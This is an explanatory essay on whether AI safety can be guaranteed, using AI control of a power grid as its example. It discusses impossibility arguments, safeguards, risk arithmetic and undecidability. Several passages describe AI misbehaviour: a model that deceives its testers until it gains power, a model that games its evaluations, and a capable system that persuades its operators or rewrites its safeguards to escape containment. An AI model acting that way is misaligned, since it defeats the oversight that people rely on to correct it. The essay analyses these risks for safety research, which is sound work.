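# Whether safety can be guaranteed against every remote failure in a fully computer-controlled world

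## What is claimed, and what a guarantee of safety would mean

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety hold that nobody can ever guarantee that a powerful AI system is safe. Their claim matters most for services that a whole society depends on at once, and electricity is the clearest example. Supply on a power grid has to match demand at every moment. Suppose a country has given an AI system the job of balancing the two, the system has done it well for years, and the engineers who could once do it by hand have retired. Can anyone guarantee that the system will never fail disastrously?

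Hendrik Hamann, chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, counts roughly 200 million access points, 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire in the grid. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports on a talk he gave in July 2026, in which he also said that the plausible scenarios for future demand, generation and weather can number in the billions, and that operators today analyse only a few of them. An AI system could analyse many more, but even the full set would include only the scenarios that somebody thought plausible.

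The claim is that nobody can guarantee the safety of a powerful AI system, because it can fail in unlimited ways and people can build only a limited set of safeguards. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has defended versions of this claim for about a decade. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) proposed a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which states that every security system eventually fails. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of a later book, repeats his point that the possible failures are infinite. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and concludes that a "safety-critical" AI system, one that engineers could trust with lives as they trust a flight computer, is logically impossible.

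### Failure modes, safeguards and the risk that remains

A failure mode is one way in which a system can go wrong. The term comes from engineering, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines it in nearly the same way. The grid system might forecast too little demand for a freezing evening and start too few power stations, or it might compute the right instruction and send it to the wrong station. Some failure modes arise from the way parts interact. In *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, RAND, an American research institute, describes running thousands of simulations of a grid with increasing numbers of operators using AI. Past a certain point, the whole grid began to perform worse because the operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. Checking each AI tool separately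 might well have revealed nothing wrong.

A safeguard is any measure that people take to prevent a failure, stop it, or limit its harm. On the grid, this could be a relay that disconnects an overloaded line, a spare power station on standby, or a small separate program that rejects any command outside fixed limits. Engineers who can run the grid without the computers are also a safeguard, called a manual fallback, which the country in the example has lost. The grid also lacks a fail-safe state, a condition that many machines enter when something goes wrong and in which they do little harm. A gas boiler can shut its valve and leave the house cold, but shutting down the grid causes the blackout that people wanted to avoid.

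Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. This definition follows *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards. The guide defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. For the grid, residual risk includes the chance that the AI system issues a bad command that the checking program lets through because it is within the permitted limits, while the spare stations are down for repair. According to the guide, every product and system has some residual risk. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on society's current values, which engineers cannot calculate.

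A remote failure is one that is possible but that people judge very unlikely. RAND, for example, warns of erratic decisions in a natural disaster that the training data barely covered. The FAA uses the word more narrowly, for failures with an average probability of roughly one in 100,000 to one in 10 million per flight hour. Most individual aircraft will never have such a failure, but it may well happen several times across a fleet. "Extremely remote" failures are less likely than that, and "extremely improbable" ones are less likely still, at about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The argument about AI covers all of these, along with failures so unfamiliar that nobody can estimate their probability.

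### Three kinds of guarantee

An absolute guarantee is the claim that a stated harm cannot happen under any circumstances. An example is the claim that the AI system will never black out the country, regardless of the weather, who attacks it or which parts break.

A conditional guarantee is a proof that a stated harm cannot happen as long as listed assumptions hold. Someone might prove that the system never issues a command that would load a power line beyond its rating, provided that the sensors report true values, the computers work as designed and nobody has altered the program. The line could still burn if a sensor reported a false value, even though the proof would be correct.

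A probabilistic guarantee is a justified upper limit on how likely a stated harm is, such as less than one nationwide blackout in 10,000 years. The hard part is justifying the limit.

People use the word "safe" for all three. On an aircraft certificate, its meaning is probabilistic and conditional. The FAA classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A manufacturer must show that each such failure is extremely improbable and that no single fault can cause it. The evidence must convincingly show that the failure will not occur in the service life of the whole fleet, provided the manufacturer builds the aircraft to the approved design and the airline flies and maintains it by approved procedures. The FAA also treats the one-in-a-billion figure as a guideline that supplements engineering judgment. Its definition of outside events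 covers lightning, icing and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, so an electricity planner who adopted the aviation standard unchanged would have to deal with attackers separately.

In a software proof, "safe" has a stricter and narrower meaning. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Its developers have proved mathematically that the code satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the result depends on: correct hardware, about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code in one version, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and well-behaved devices with direct access to memory. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. The developers reasonably count this list as a strength, because a reviewer can examine a few specific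 assumptions far more easily than many thousands of lines of code. They also write that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and the proof then no longer applies to that machine.

Promises to the public usually don't include a probability or a list of assumptions. Saseendran (2026), in *Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network*, described an AI system that Dubai's electricity and water authority had announced for June 2026 as "ensuring consistent electricity during peak summer demand". The phrase is the newspaper's, and it would be unfair to read it as an engineering claim, but most people hear about the reliability of their power supply in this form. ISO/IEC warn that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and they advise writers of standards to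 avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". When a minister calls the grid safe, many listeners will hear an absolute guarantee, though the minister may mean only that engineers have reduced the risk to a tolerable level.

If the researchers deny only that safety can be guaranteed absolutely, they are right, but helmets can't offer that guarantee either. Their claim is significant only if it also rules out a conditional guarantee whose assumptions hold in practice, or a probabilistic guarantee tight enough for the harm at stake. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker give a reason for requiring an absolute guarantee. In cybersecurity, they argue, defenders can aim to reduce the number of successful attacks because people recover from most of them. But a single failure of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, might leave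 no chance of recovery, so the goal must be zero failures, which they say is unattainable.

### How far computers are in control

A fully computer-controlled world is a society whose essential services all run on software, with little or no manual fallback. It is the extreme end of a scale of reliance on software, and no country has reached it. At the lowest level, software produces a forecast and a person decides what to do with it. At the next, software acts while a person watches and can step in. Beyond that, software acts faster than anyone can follow, so watching it no longer gives people control. At the extreme end, people have lost the skills and equipment to do the work themselves. Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict" is an early portrayal of such a world, in which four Machines manage the economies of the Earth's four regions and their apparent mistakes turn out to be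 deliberate.

Ordinary software has run parts of the electricity system for decades. AI is a more recent addition and is used mostly to advise people. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, adds demand forecasts and decisions about which equipment to maintain first. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory are working with Amazon on tools for storms and cyberattacks. One of them says in AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* that the aim is to "augment human oversight".

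Some uses of AI already go beyond advising operators. According to RAND, grid operators in several countries have begun to use AI to isolate faults, so the grid operates by the second, much faster than human operators can respond. Saseendran reports that Dubai's utility launched an AI controller in 2025 that can run a gas turbine autonomously. This is direct control, although running one turbine is far from running a national grid.

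It is hard to be more exact because the utilities have not published what they run. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, knows that utilities in his state use AI, but the extent is not public. *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (WSHU, 2026) describes his petition to find out. In September 2026, New York regulators voted to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. Walton (2026) quotes the regulators' reasons in his headline, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. The utilities may not know much more themselves. An expert told Wilden that most could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. That is worrying for manual fallback, because a company that cannot work out what its system did will struggle to take over from it. This inability is also one of the things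 holding back wider use, so for now it slows movement along the scale.

### Why remote failures count

A common way to weigh a risk is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Suppose a blackout has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 100,000 people. That comes to ten expected deaths a year, the same as an accident that kills ten people every year. But the yearly accident is easier to manage, because engineers can study it and make it rarer, while they have no blackout of that kind to study until one happens.

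Aviation rules also lower the permitted probability of a failure as its harm grows. The FAA allows failures that significantly reduce safety margins about once in 100,000 flight hours, failures that could kill a few people about once in 10 million, and catastrophic ones about once in a billion. The worst harm on this scale is the loss of one aircraft. The collapse of a national grid would do far more harm, so by the same reasoning its permitted probability would have to be much lower than one in a billion.

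Then there is the number of chances. If a failure has probability p in each hour, and the hours are independent of one another, the probability that it happens at least once in N hours is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−pN). Let p be one in a billion and let the AI system run one country's grid for 50 years, or 438,000 hours. The chance of at least one such failure is about 1 in 2,300. Now let 200 countries do the same, each with its own independent system, and the chance that the failure happens somewhere rises to about 8 percent. (If they all bought the same system, one fault could hit every grid together, and no neighbour would have power to spare.)

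That calculation covers a single failure mode, and real systems have many. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure already allows for this. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall aim was less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. On the assumption that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per flight hour. If the grid system had 100 such failure modes at the same rate, the chance of disaster in one country over 50 years would be about 4 percent, and at least one disaster across 200 countries would be all but certain. These results depend heavily on the figure of 100, which is an assumption about airliners, and nobody has a comparable count for a powerful AI system.

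## The argument from unlimited failures and limited safeguards

If Yampolskiy is right that the possible failures are infinite, nobody can ever list them all. People cannot predict them all either, he argues in *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, and security patches, which close one known weakness at a time, may not be enough. Other writers reach similar conclusions from the limits of testing and the limits of control. None of them lays out every step, but together their arguments come to this:

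1. A powerful AI system can fail in an unlimited number of ways.
2. People can build only a limited number of safeguards.
3. Each safeguard covers only a limited number of failure modes.
4. So some failure modes have no safeguard against them.
5. Given enough time, one of these failures will happen.
6. If the system is powerful enough, a single failure could be a catastrophe with no recovery.
7. So nobody can guarantee that the system is safe.

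The argument depends on the premise that each safeguard covers only a limited number of failure modes, which usually goes unstated. Without the premise about time, the argument shows at most that a catastrophe is possible, which is enough to rule out an absolute guarantee. Adding that premise supports the stronger conclusion that a catastrophe will eventually happen.

### Four versions of the argument

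The 2016 version of the argument, by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, relies on historical examples. They list forged signatures, picked locks, prison escapes and hacked computers, and claim that every safety or security measure in thousands of years has eventually failed. They also compile a timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016, including a false nuclear alarm in 1983 and a fatal crash of a self-driving car, and conclude that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. They tell anyone whose security system has not failed yet to "just wait longer". Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, repeated the claim that every security system eventually fails, this time in an academic journal.

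Despite its name, their Fundamental Theorem of Security is a generalisation from examples, and failures are easier to collect than successes. Histories of crime, for instance, do not record the locks that were never picked. They mention in their introduction that computers learned to play a perfect game of checkers in 2007. A program that plays perfectly will never lose, though the machine it runs on may break. Yampolskiy (2020) similarly concedes in *On Controllability of AI* that a fixed program for noughts and crosses, which people can check line by line, is safe in every sense.

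That paper is mainly about the opposite extreme, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy chooses it because anyone who could control such a system could also control every simpler one. But even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, engineers may be able to control a grid system that cannot rewrite itself and does only one job. He leaves the easier cases for future work, and these include many of the systems that a country might connect to its power supply.

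Later versions of the argument rely less on history. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues from the limits of testing in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025). He writes that ChatGPT seems to have about 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Because users can type anything into it and put it in any situation, the number of functions it could have learned, meaning rules that link inputs to outputs, is in effect infinite. Researchers can test only a tiny part of the possible situations. They also cannot test the most important ones, he argues, because language models have never had real power over critical infrastructure. Researchers can only simulate that power and hope that the results carry over.

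He then compares two functions. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until gaining power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that midnight gives the same result for both, so none of these tests can show which function a model has learned. The date has now passed, which rules out that function but not the others with later dates.

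"Infinite" is, strictly speaking, an exaggeration. A model that reads exactly 1,000 words at a time, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can receive 10^5000 different inputs. Arvan notes that even chess, which by his figures has at most 10^123 possible moves, has more possible moves than there are atoms in the universe. Nobody could test 10^5000 inputs, so his argument is just as strong with "more than anyone could ever list" in place of "infinitely many".

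A more serious problem is that the comparison of the two functions applies equally to a bridge. Every inspection so far is consistent with the bridge standing until next Tuesday and then collapsing for no reason, a version of Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Engineers ignore that possibility because they know how steel behaves, and nothing in its behaviour depends on the date. Arvan does have a reason to worry more about language models, because they can recognise a test and give the answers that are likely to satisfy the testers, whereas a bridge behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. That is a good reason to distrust test results, but it does not prove that nobody can ever know what a model has learned, since it is a fact about how certain models behave, which researchers can investigate and perhaps change.

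Arvan's remedy is the one societies use on people: police, military and social practices that encourage good behaviour and deter bad. This remedy can't guarantee safety, because nobody can prove that a particular person will never commit a crime, and Arvan seems to accept this limit.

The fourth version, by the systems theorist Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, whom he mentored, is about the limits of control. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen argues that keeping an AI system's effects on the world within bounds requires feedback, so something has to detect the effects and correct them. But the outside world contains an "in effect, uncountable" number of interactions, and a finite set of hardware components cannot measure and model them all.

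Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, summarises the argument in nine steps without endorsing it. A superintelligence that maintains itself cannot foresee every effect of repairing, upgrading and copying its parts. Some of the changed parts will happen to behave in ways that help them last and multiply, and natural selection will favour these over parts that serve the original goals. According to the fifth step, preventing this would take more control than any system can have. The original goals then gradually lose out. Because machines and living things need different conditions, and the machines have the advantage, they eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for life, whatever goals people first gave them.

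Readers who replied to Petillo agreed that the fifth step is the crux. He writes that proving it is beyond the scope of his post. When one reader asked for a link to the proof, a defender of the argument asked for patience. Another reader replied under *What if Alignment is Not Enough* that building protections takes intelligence, so a superintelligence should find it easier than people do to keep its own parts under control. A third accepted that some small errors are nearly inevitable but saw no reason they must build up until the whole system fails, since people already run many systems with very low failure rates.

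Petillo compares a gas in a closed container with three bodies in orbit around one another. The gas has an enormous number of molecules, but their movements average out, so its pressure is easy to predict. With the three bodies, small errors in a prediction of their paths grow exponentially. Whether control is possible therefore depends on whether errors cancel out or grow, as well as on the number of interactions, and the answer can differ from one harm to another. Landry and Ellen are clearly right that a finite controller cannot track everything in an open world, but they also need to show that guaranteeing safety requires it to track everything.

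### Blocking causes and blocking outcomes

The step from unlimited failures to uncovered failures is valid if every safeguard works from a list of causes. A virus scanner that recognises viruses by their code blocks the ones on its list and lets new ones through. A limited number of safeguards, each with a limited list, can cover only a limited number of failure modes, so an unlimited number will always be left over. Yampolskiy's security patches fit this description fairly well.

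But a limited number of safeguards can cover an unlimited number of failures if at least one of them covers an unlimited number by itself. There are infinitely many whole numbers, for example, but two groups, the odd numbers and the even numbers, include them all. Similarly, a fuse has a thin metal strip that melts when too much current flows through it. This cuts the current whether the cause is a broken kettle, a nail through a cable or a fault that no electrician has ever seen.

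Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, wrote in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." He was criticizing people who declare safe AI impossible, since they are making a claim about every design that anyone will ever think of. The premise that each safeguard covers only a limited number of failure modes is also a universal claim, and the fuse is a counterexample to it.

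The fuse does not show that anyone can make a superintelligence safe, and Yudkowsky was hardly optimistic about that. In the same passage he thought it more likely that the problem has a solution and that nobody will find it in time. People also do sometimes prove universal impossibility claims. Nobody can trisect every angle with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, and mathematicians know this without having tried every method. Yudkowsky distinguished this kind of impossibility, a proof from stated axioms, from the everyday kind that means "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says that he is aiming for a proof. The argument from unlimited failures does not provide one, because it relies on a false premise about safeguards. (His arguments from undecidability, which concern what any computer program can work out about other programs, do not use that premise.)

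The power grid has safeguards that work like a fuse. When demand exceeds supply on an alternating-current grid, the frequency of the current drops. Automatic relays measure the frequency and disconnect some customers if it falls too far, whether the shortfall came from a cold evening, a broken power station or a bad command from the AI system. The relays only have to measure one quantity that all these causes affect, so they don't have to track the uncountable interactions that Ellen describes. They can still fail to prevent a blackout if the shortfall is larger than the demand they can disconnect, or if the frequency drops faster than they can act. Their guarantee is therefore conditional on the size and speed of the shortfall, which engineers can study without listing every cause.

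Engineers can also guard against failures that nobody has thought of by listing the permitted actions and blocking everything else. Suppose the AI system can choose only from 200 approved commands. It cannot take an action that nobody imagined, because that action is not on the list. But harmless commands can do harm in combination, and 200 commands allow about 10^23 sequences of ten, which the engineers have not examined. They could add a program that calculates the state of the grid after each command and rejects any command that would take the grid outside safe limits. This would cover sequences too, if the program's model of the grid is accurate and the limits are in fact safe. A mathematical proof can sometimes establish such a result for infinitely many cases at once.

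None of these safeguards is perfect. Someone may have fitted a fuse with the wrong rating or replaced it with a piece of wire, and a current too small to melt a fuse can still kill a person. The remaining risk comes from failures of the fuse and from harms it was never meant to prevent. This is still much better than having to anticipate an endless list of causes, because a fuse is a simple object that a manufacturer can test by the thousand.

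### Harms that a safeguard can block by outcome

A fuse works because all the current that could overheat the cable has to pass through it. To block a harm whatever its cause, a safeguard similarly needs a point that every route to the harm passes through, and something measurable there that distinguishes the harm from normal operation. It must also act in time and do less damage than it prevents.

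Many physical and financial harms meet these conditions fairly well. A mechanical stop can prevent a valve from opening too far, whatever the software commands. A bank can cap the daily payments from an account, which limits the loss whether the AI system made an error, was misled by a fraud or pursued a goal nobody intended.

A general AI system, one that can work on almost any task, can also do harm through what it tells people. Its output is mostly text and code, which people use elsewhere. It might persuade an engineer that a relay is unnecessary, or write a control program with a hidden flaw. The damage may happen months later in another city, and no simple measurement of the text would have distinguished it from good advice. A filter would have to assess what the text means and what someone might do with it. In practice it would recognise the kinds of harm its designers had thought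 of, so it would be another safeguard that works from a list.

A nationwide blackout is hard to block for a different reason. Relays can protect each power line by disconnecting it, but the electricity then flows through the remaining lines and may overload those too. If enough relays disconnect their lines, they cause the blackout together, even though each one acted correctly. Since the grid has no fail-safe state, it is much easier to block the destruction of its equipment by outcome than to block the loss of supply.

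Some harms have no identifiable moment at which a safeguard could act. *Lenses of Control* (Petillo, 2024) uses jet planes as an example. Engineers have mostly succeeded in preventing crashes, but they have put far less effort into controlling what jets do to society, including the harm to people who do not fly and the influence of military uses on later designs. Engineers can design against a crash because it is a definite event, but nobody could install a device that trips when air travel has changed society too much. Petillo thinks critics who cite low failure rates have failures like crashes in mind, whereas Landry and Ellen are concerned with the wider effects.

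If so, fuses and relays do not refute Landry and Ellen's prediction about the distant future, and that prediction does not undermine a guarantee about a particular power line. The loss of manual fallback is one of these wider effects. It happens as engineers retire and nobody trains replacements, so no single command from the AI system causes it and no relay could detect it. But it happens slowly, so people have years to notice it and start training again. Petillo similarly considers climate change solvable because people can still change their policies and technology. He doubts that this would remain true once sufficiently advanced AI exists.

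Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a way to look for points at which to block a catastrophe. They divide it into stages, including the first failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the loss of any way to recover. They insist that each transition needs its own evidence, and that the existence of failure modes alone does not show that AI threatens humanity's survival. Blocking a transition that a pathway depends on reduces the risk from that pathway. On the grid, for example, separating the network into regions that can run independently would limit the spread of a failure whatever started it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people must still check for other routes and shared weaknesses. Separating the grid would help little, for instance, if every region ran the same faulty software.

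All this assumes that the AI system cannot get around the safeguard. An accidental fault, such as a nail through a cable, involves no attempt to avoid the fuse, but a capable system pursuing a goal might find a way around its safeguards. Yampolskiy distinguishes methods that limit what a system can do, such as restricted environments and shut-off mechanisms, from methods that shape what it is trying to do. He reports general agreement that the first kind can contain a superintelligence only temporarily. This concern seems reasonable for a system that can persuade its operators or rewrite the software of its safeguards. It applies much less to a mechanical stop on a valve, provided that the system cannot get a robot or an engineer to remove it.

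Tight limits also make a system less useful. A controller that can issue only 200 commands cannot invent a better way to restart the grid after a storm. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Yampolskiy accepts this trade and suggests looking for a balance in which people give up some capability for some control. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker went further and argued that people could get most of the benefits of AI from systems that do one job and cannot switch to another without substantial redesign. A grid controller with a fixed list of commands is close to what they recommend, and the argument from unlimited failures is weakest against such a system.

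### How much risk infinitely many failure modes carry

Any real system will leave some failure modes uncovered. How much they matter depends on their probabilities, and a large number of failure modes does not necessarily mean a large risk. The number depends partly on how finely people divide failures. For example, a forecast of electricity demand can be too low by 100 megawatts, 100.1 or 100.01, and someone could count each error as a separate failure mode. That would give infinitely many failure modes, but their combined probability would be that of a single event, a forecast that is too low by about 100 megawatts. A spare power station that can supply 500 megawatts would cover them all.

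Even if infinitely many failure modes really are different from one another, their total probability can be small. If they are ranked from most to least likely, and mode i has a probability of 0.01/2^i of happening in any year, then the first has a probability of 0.005, the second 0.0025, and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.01, so the chance that at least one failure happens in a given year is at most 0.01. If engineers completely fix the ten most likely modes, the probabilities of the rest add up to 0.01/2^10, or about 0.00001. The infinitely many remaining modes would together cause a failure about once in 100,000 years.

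The result depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink. Suppose instead that mode i has a yearly probability of 0.01/(i(i+1)). The first mode still has a probability of 0.005, and the total is still 0.01, because each term equals 0.01/i − 0.01/(i+1) and all but the first 0.01 cancels. But the rarest failures now make up more of that total. After n fixes the remaining total is 0.01/(n+1), so ten fixes leave about 0.0009, roughly 90 times as much as in the first case. Engineers would have to fix about a thousand failure modes to reduce the total to 0.00001. Over 50 years, the risk remaining after ten fixes would be about 0.05 percent in the first case and more than 4 percent in the second.

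Both examples assume that the failure probabilities add up to a finite total. If the failures are independent and none is certain on its own, this must be true of any system with a real chance of getting through the year, because an infinite total would make at least one failure certain within that time. When the total is finite, a limited number of perfect fixes can bring the remaining risk below any chosen level. Infinitely many failure modes therefore do not rule out a probabilistic guarantee, however strict, but the number of fixes needed could be far more than people can manage.

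The calculation also makes the engineers' job look easier than it is, because it assumes they know which failures are most likely. In reality, they fix the ones they know about. Suppose they fix every failure mode from the second to the millionth but miss the first. In both examples, the remaining risk is still slightly more than 0.005 a year, over half the original risk. Yampolskiy's worry about unpredictable failures is justified here, and it would be just as justified if the system had only 20 failure modes and the engineers had missed the worst one.

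They also cannot easily find out by testing which of the two examples describes their system. After ten fixes, a system of the second kind has about a 91 percent chance of running for a century without a failure, and a system of the first kind has an even higher chance. A century without a failure would therefore be very weak evidence of which kind they have.

### "Just wait longer"

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker claim that failure will eventually happen, not just that some risk remains. If their theorem is right, a system with a long record without failure just hasn't run long enough to fail. This is correct for some systems. If the risk of failure is 1 percent every year, and each year is independent of the others, the probability of surviving 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. That probability keeps falling towards zero, so failure is certain in the long run.

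Now suppose that the risk is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that. Over an infinite future, the yearly risks add up to 2 percent. The probability that the system ever fails cannot exceed that sum, so it has at least a 98 percent chance of surviving forever, even though a failure remains possible every year.

A falling risk is not enough unless it falls quickly. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the yearly risks add up without limit and the system will fail eventually. But the chance of survival would take nearly 10^30 years to drop to one half, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

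| Yearly risk of failure | Survives 100 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent every year | 37 percent | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1 percent divided by the number of the year | 95 percent | 91 percent | 0 |
| 1 percent, halving every year | 98 percent | 98 percent | 98 percent |

Whether "just wait longer" is good advice therefore depends on how the risk changes over time, and we can't work that out for an AI system from the history of picked locks. There is reason to expect the risk to fall, because engineers learn from breakdowns and near misses and add safeguards. If they added one safeguard a year, and each caught half of the failures that got past all the others, the risk would halve every year, as in the example. Real safeguards tend to share weaknesses, so the improvement would probably be slower and might stop.

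There are also reasons to expect the risk to stay the same or rise. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that with a superintelligent system, nobody will have the chance to learn from a failure, and only one test run will ever be possible. Even with a less powerful system, the operators may replace the software every few years. If each new version brings the risk back to 1 percent, the system will eventually fail, just as it would if the risk had never fallen. Attackers learn from experience too. Halving the risk every year would be difficult when the system's software, surroundings and attackers keep changing.

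A permanent guarantee may also be more than anyone needs. In a comment on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one reader was willing to assume that Landry and Ellen's proofs are correct over infinite time, because everything possible happens in infinite time. The reader wrote that the relevant question is whether it would happen before the universe ends. (Not everything possible has to happen even in infinite time, since a failure whose risk halves every year stays possible but may never happen.) Petillo answered that the arguments he was summarising do not assume infinite time. They then need an estimate of how fast the process runs, which his summary does not give.

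A grid controller with a service life of 30 years only has to work for those 30 years. It has to forecast demand well enough for spare capacity to make up for its errors, not predict everything that will ever happen. If its risk of catastrophic failure is a constant one in a million per year, it would fail eventually if people kept it running forever, so the Fundamental Theorem is true of it. But it has a 99.997 percent chance of reaching retirement without such a failure.

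"Nobody can guarantee that the system will not fail" is therefore a much weaker claim than "the system will fail". The weaker claim is true whenever any uncovered failure mode has a probability above zero. The stronger claim requires risk that keeps adding up without limit, and even then it doesn't establish when the system will fail. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker make both claims in the same paper. Their theorem is the stronger claim, but they conclude that people will end up, at best, with a "probabilistically safe system", which might never fail.

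Yampolskiy replies that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. Refusing even a small chance of losing everything is understandable, but it is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and it does not make all imperfect systems equally dangerous. Neither the system with a constant risk of 1 percent a year nor the one whose risk halves every year is guaranteed to be safe. But if a failure of either would end humanity, the first has a 63 percent chance of doing so within a century, and the second has at most a 2 percent chance of ever doing so.

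## What undecidability results show about proving AI systems safe

Yampolskiy also has an argument that does not depend on how safeguards work or how long people wait. It starts from a 1936 result by the British mathematician Alan Turing, who found a yes-or-no question that no single program can answer correctly in every case. Mathematicians call such questions undecidable. "Is this program safe?" is also undecidable, which seems to mean that nobody can prove an AI system safe, even with unlimited time and money.

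### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts to ten stops, while one that keeps adding one to a number, with no instruction to stop, runs for ever. For some programs, nobody knows which will happen. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture there is no such number, but mathematicians have been unable to prove or refute this since 1742. The halting problem is to find a single method that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input.

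Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose there were such a method, written as a program called the predictor. A second program could then give its own code to the predictor and do the opposite of what was predicted. If the prediction is "stops", it loops for ever, and if the prediction is "runs for ever", it stops. Either way, the predictor is wrong about this program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the predictor to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. An author can always prove the catalogue wrong by looking up her own book and doing the opposite of what it lists.

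A perfect safety checker is impossible because it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For any program T, someone could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then opens every circuit breaker in the country. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so the checker could determine whether any program stops by checking the new program built from it.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others do not, no method can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. The proof again puts T in front of another program. If T stops, the combination goes on to behave like the second program, and if T never stops, it produces no output. The second program is chosen so that the combination has the behaviour in only one of these two cases, so a checker for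 the behaviour would reveal whether T stops.

Rice's theorem covers only a program's behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives an example of a property it doesn't cover, whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. Safety is about what a system does, so the theorem applies to it.

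### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this reasoning to argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence. The paper models the superintelligence as a machine that runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world. Containing the machine requires two functions. Harm(R, D) decides whether running R on D would harm humans, and Control(R, D) lets the program run only if it would not.

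"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" does not define harm. It assumes only that the machine has at least one instruction, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time. The paper constructs a program that runs any chosen program T and then HarmHumans(), as in the circuit-breaker example, and concludes that Harm is undecidable. Control depends on Harm, so it cannot work either.

This result is much narrower than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues define a containment strategy as one that must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and must let it act otherwise. A strategy that blocks everything would prevent all the harm but fail the second requirement. The theorem therefore rules out sorting harmful from harmless actions perfectly, but a strategy that sometimes blocks harmless ones is still possible. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice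 people will have to accept some errors when they judge whether a machine is harmful. Those errors can all be cases where something harmless is judged harmful.

They also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, because problems like epidemics and climate change are too hard for a restricted one. That may be true, but a machine that can run any program need not be able to act on every result. An ordinary laptop can run Goldbach's program, and although nobody can say whether the program will finish, the laptop can't open a circuit breaker it isn't connected to. If an AI system on the grid can issue only approved commands, engineers could prove something about those commands without predicting the system's calculations, unless the system can persuade someone to bypass that restriction.

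### Every program and one program

Undecidability results show that no single method can decide whether each possible program is safe, including programs written specifically to defeat that method. This does not imply that a particular program cannot be proved safe, and it leaves open what people can prove about a program they have chosen. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is safe by any reasonable standard, and this can be proved in one line.

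Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a case that illustrates the difference, although they use it to show how hard containment would be. Among simple machines with a given number of states, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No method can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. The researchers reported in 2021 that the best known five-state machine wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps and that about 40 others were unresolved. In 2024 an online group of volunteers resolved all of them and proved, with a computer checking every step, that the record could not be beaten. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the volunteers needed special arguments for the hardest machines, and no fixed collection of arguments will work for every number of states. The best six-state machine in the 2021 paper ran for more than 10^36,534 steps.

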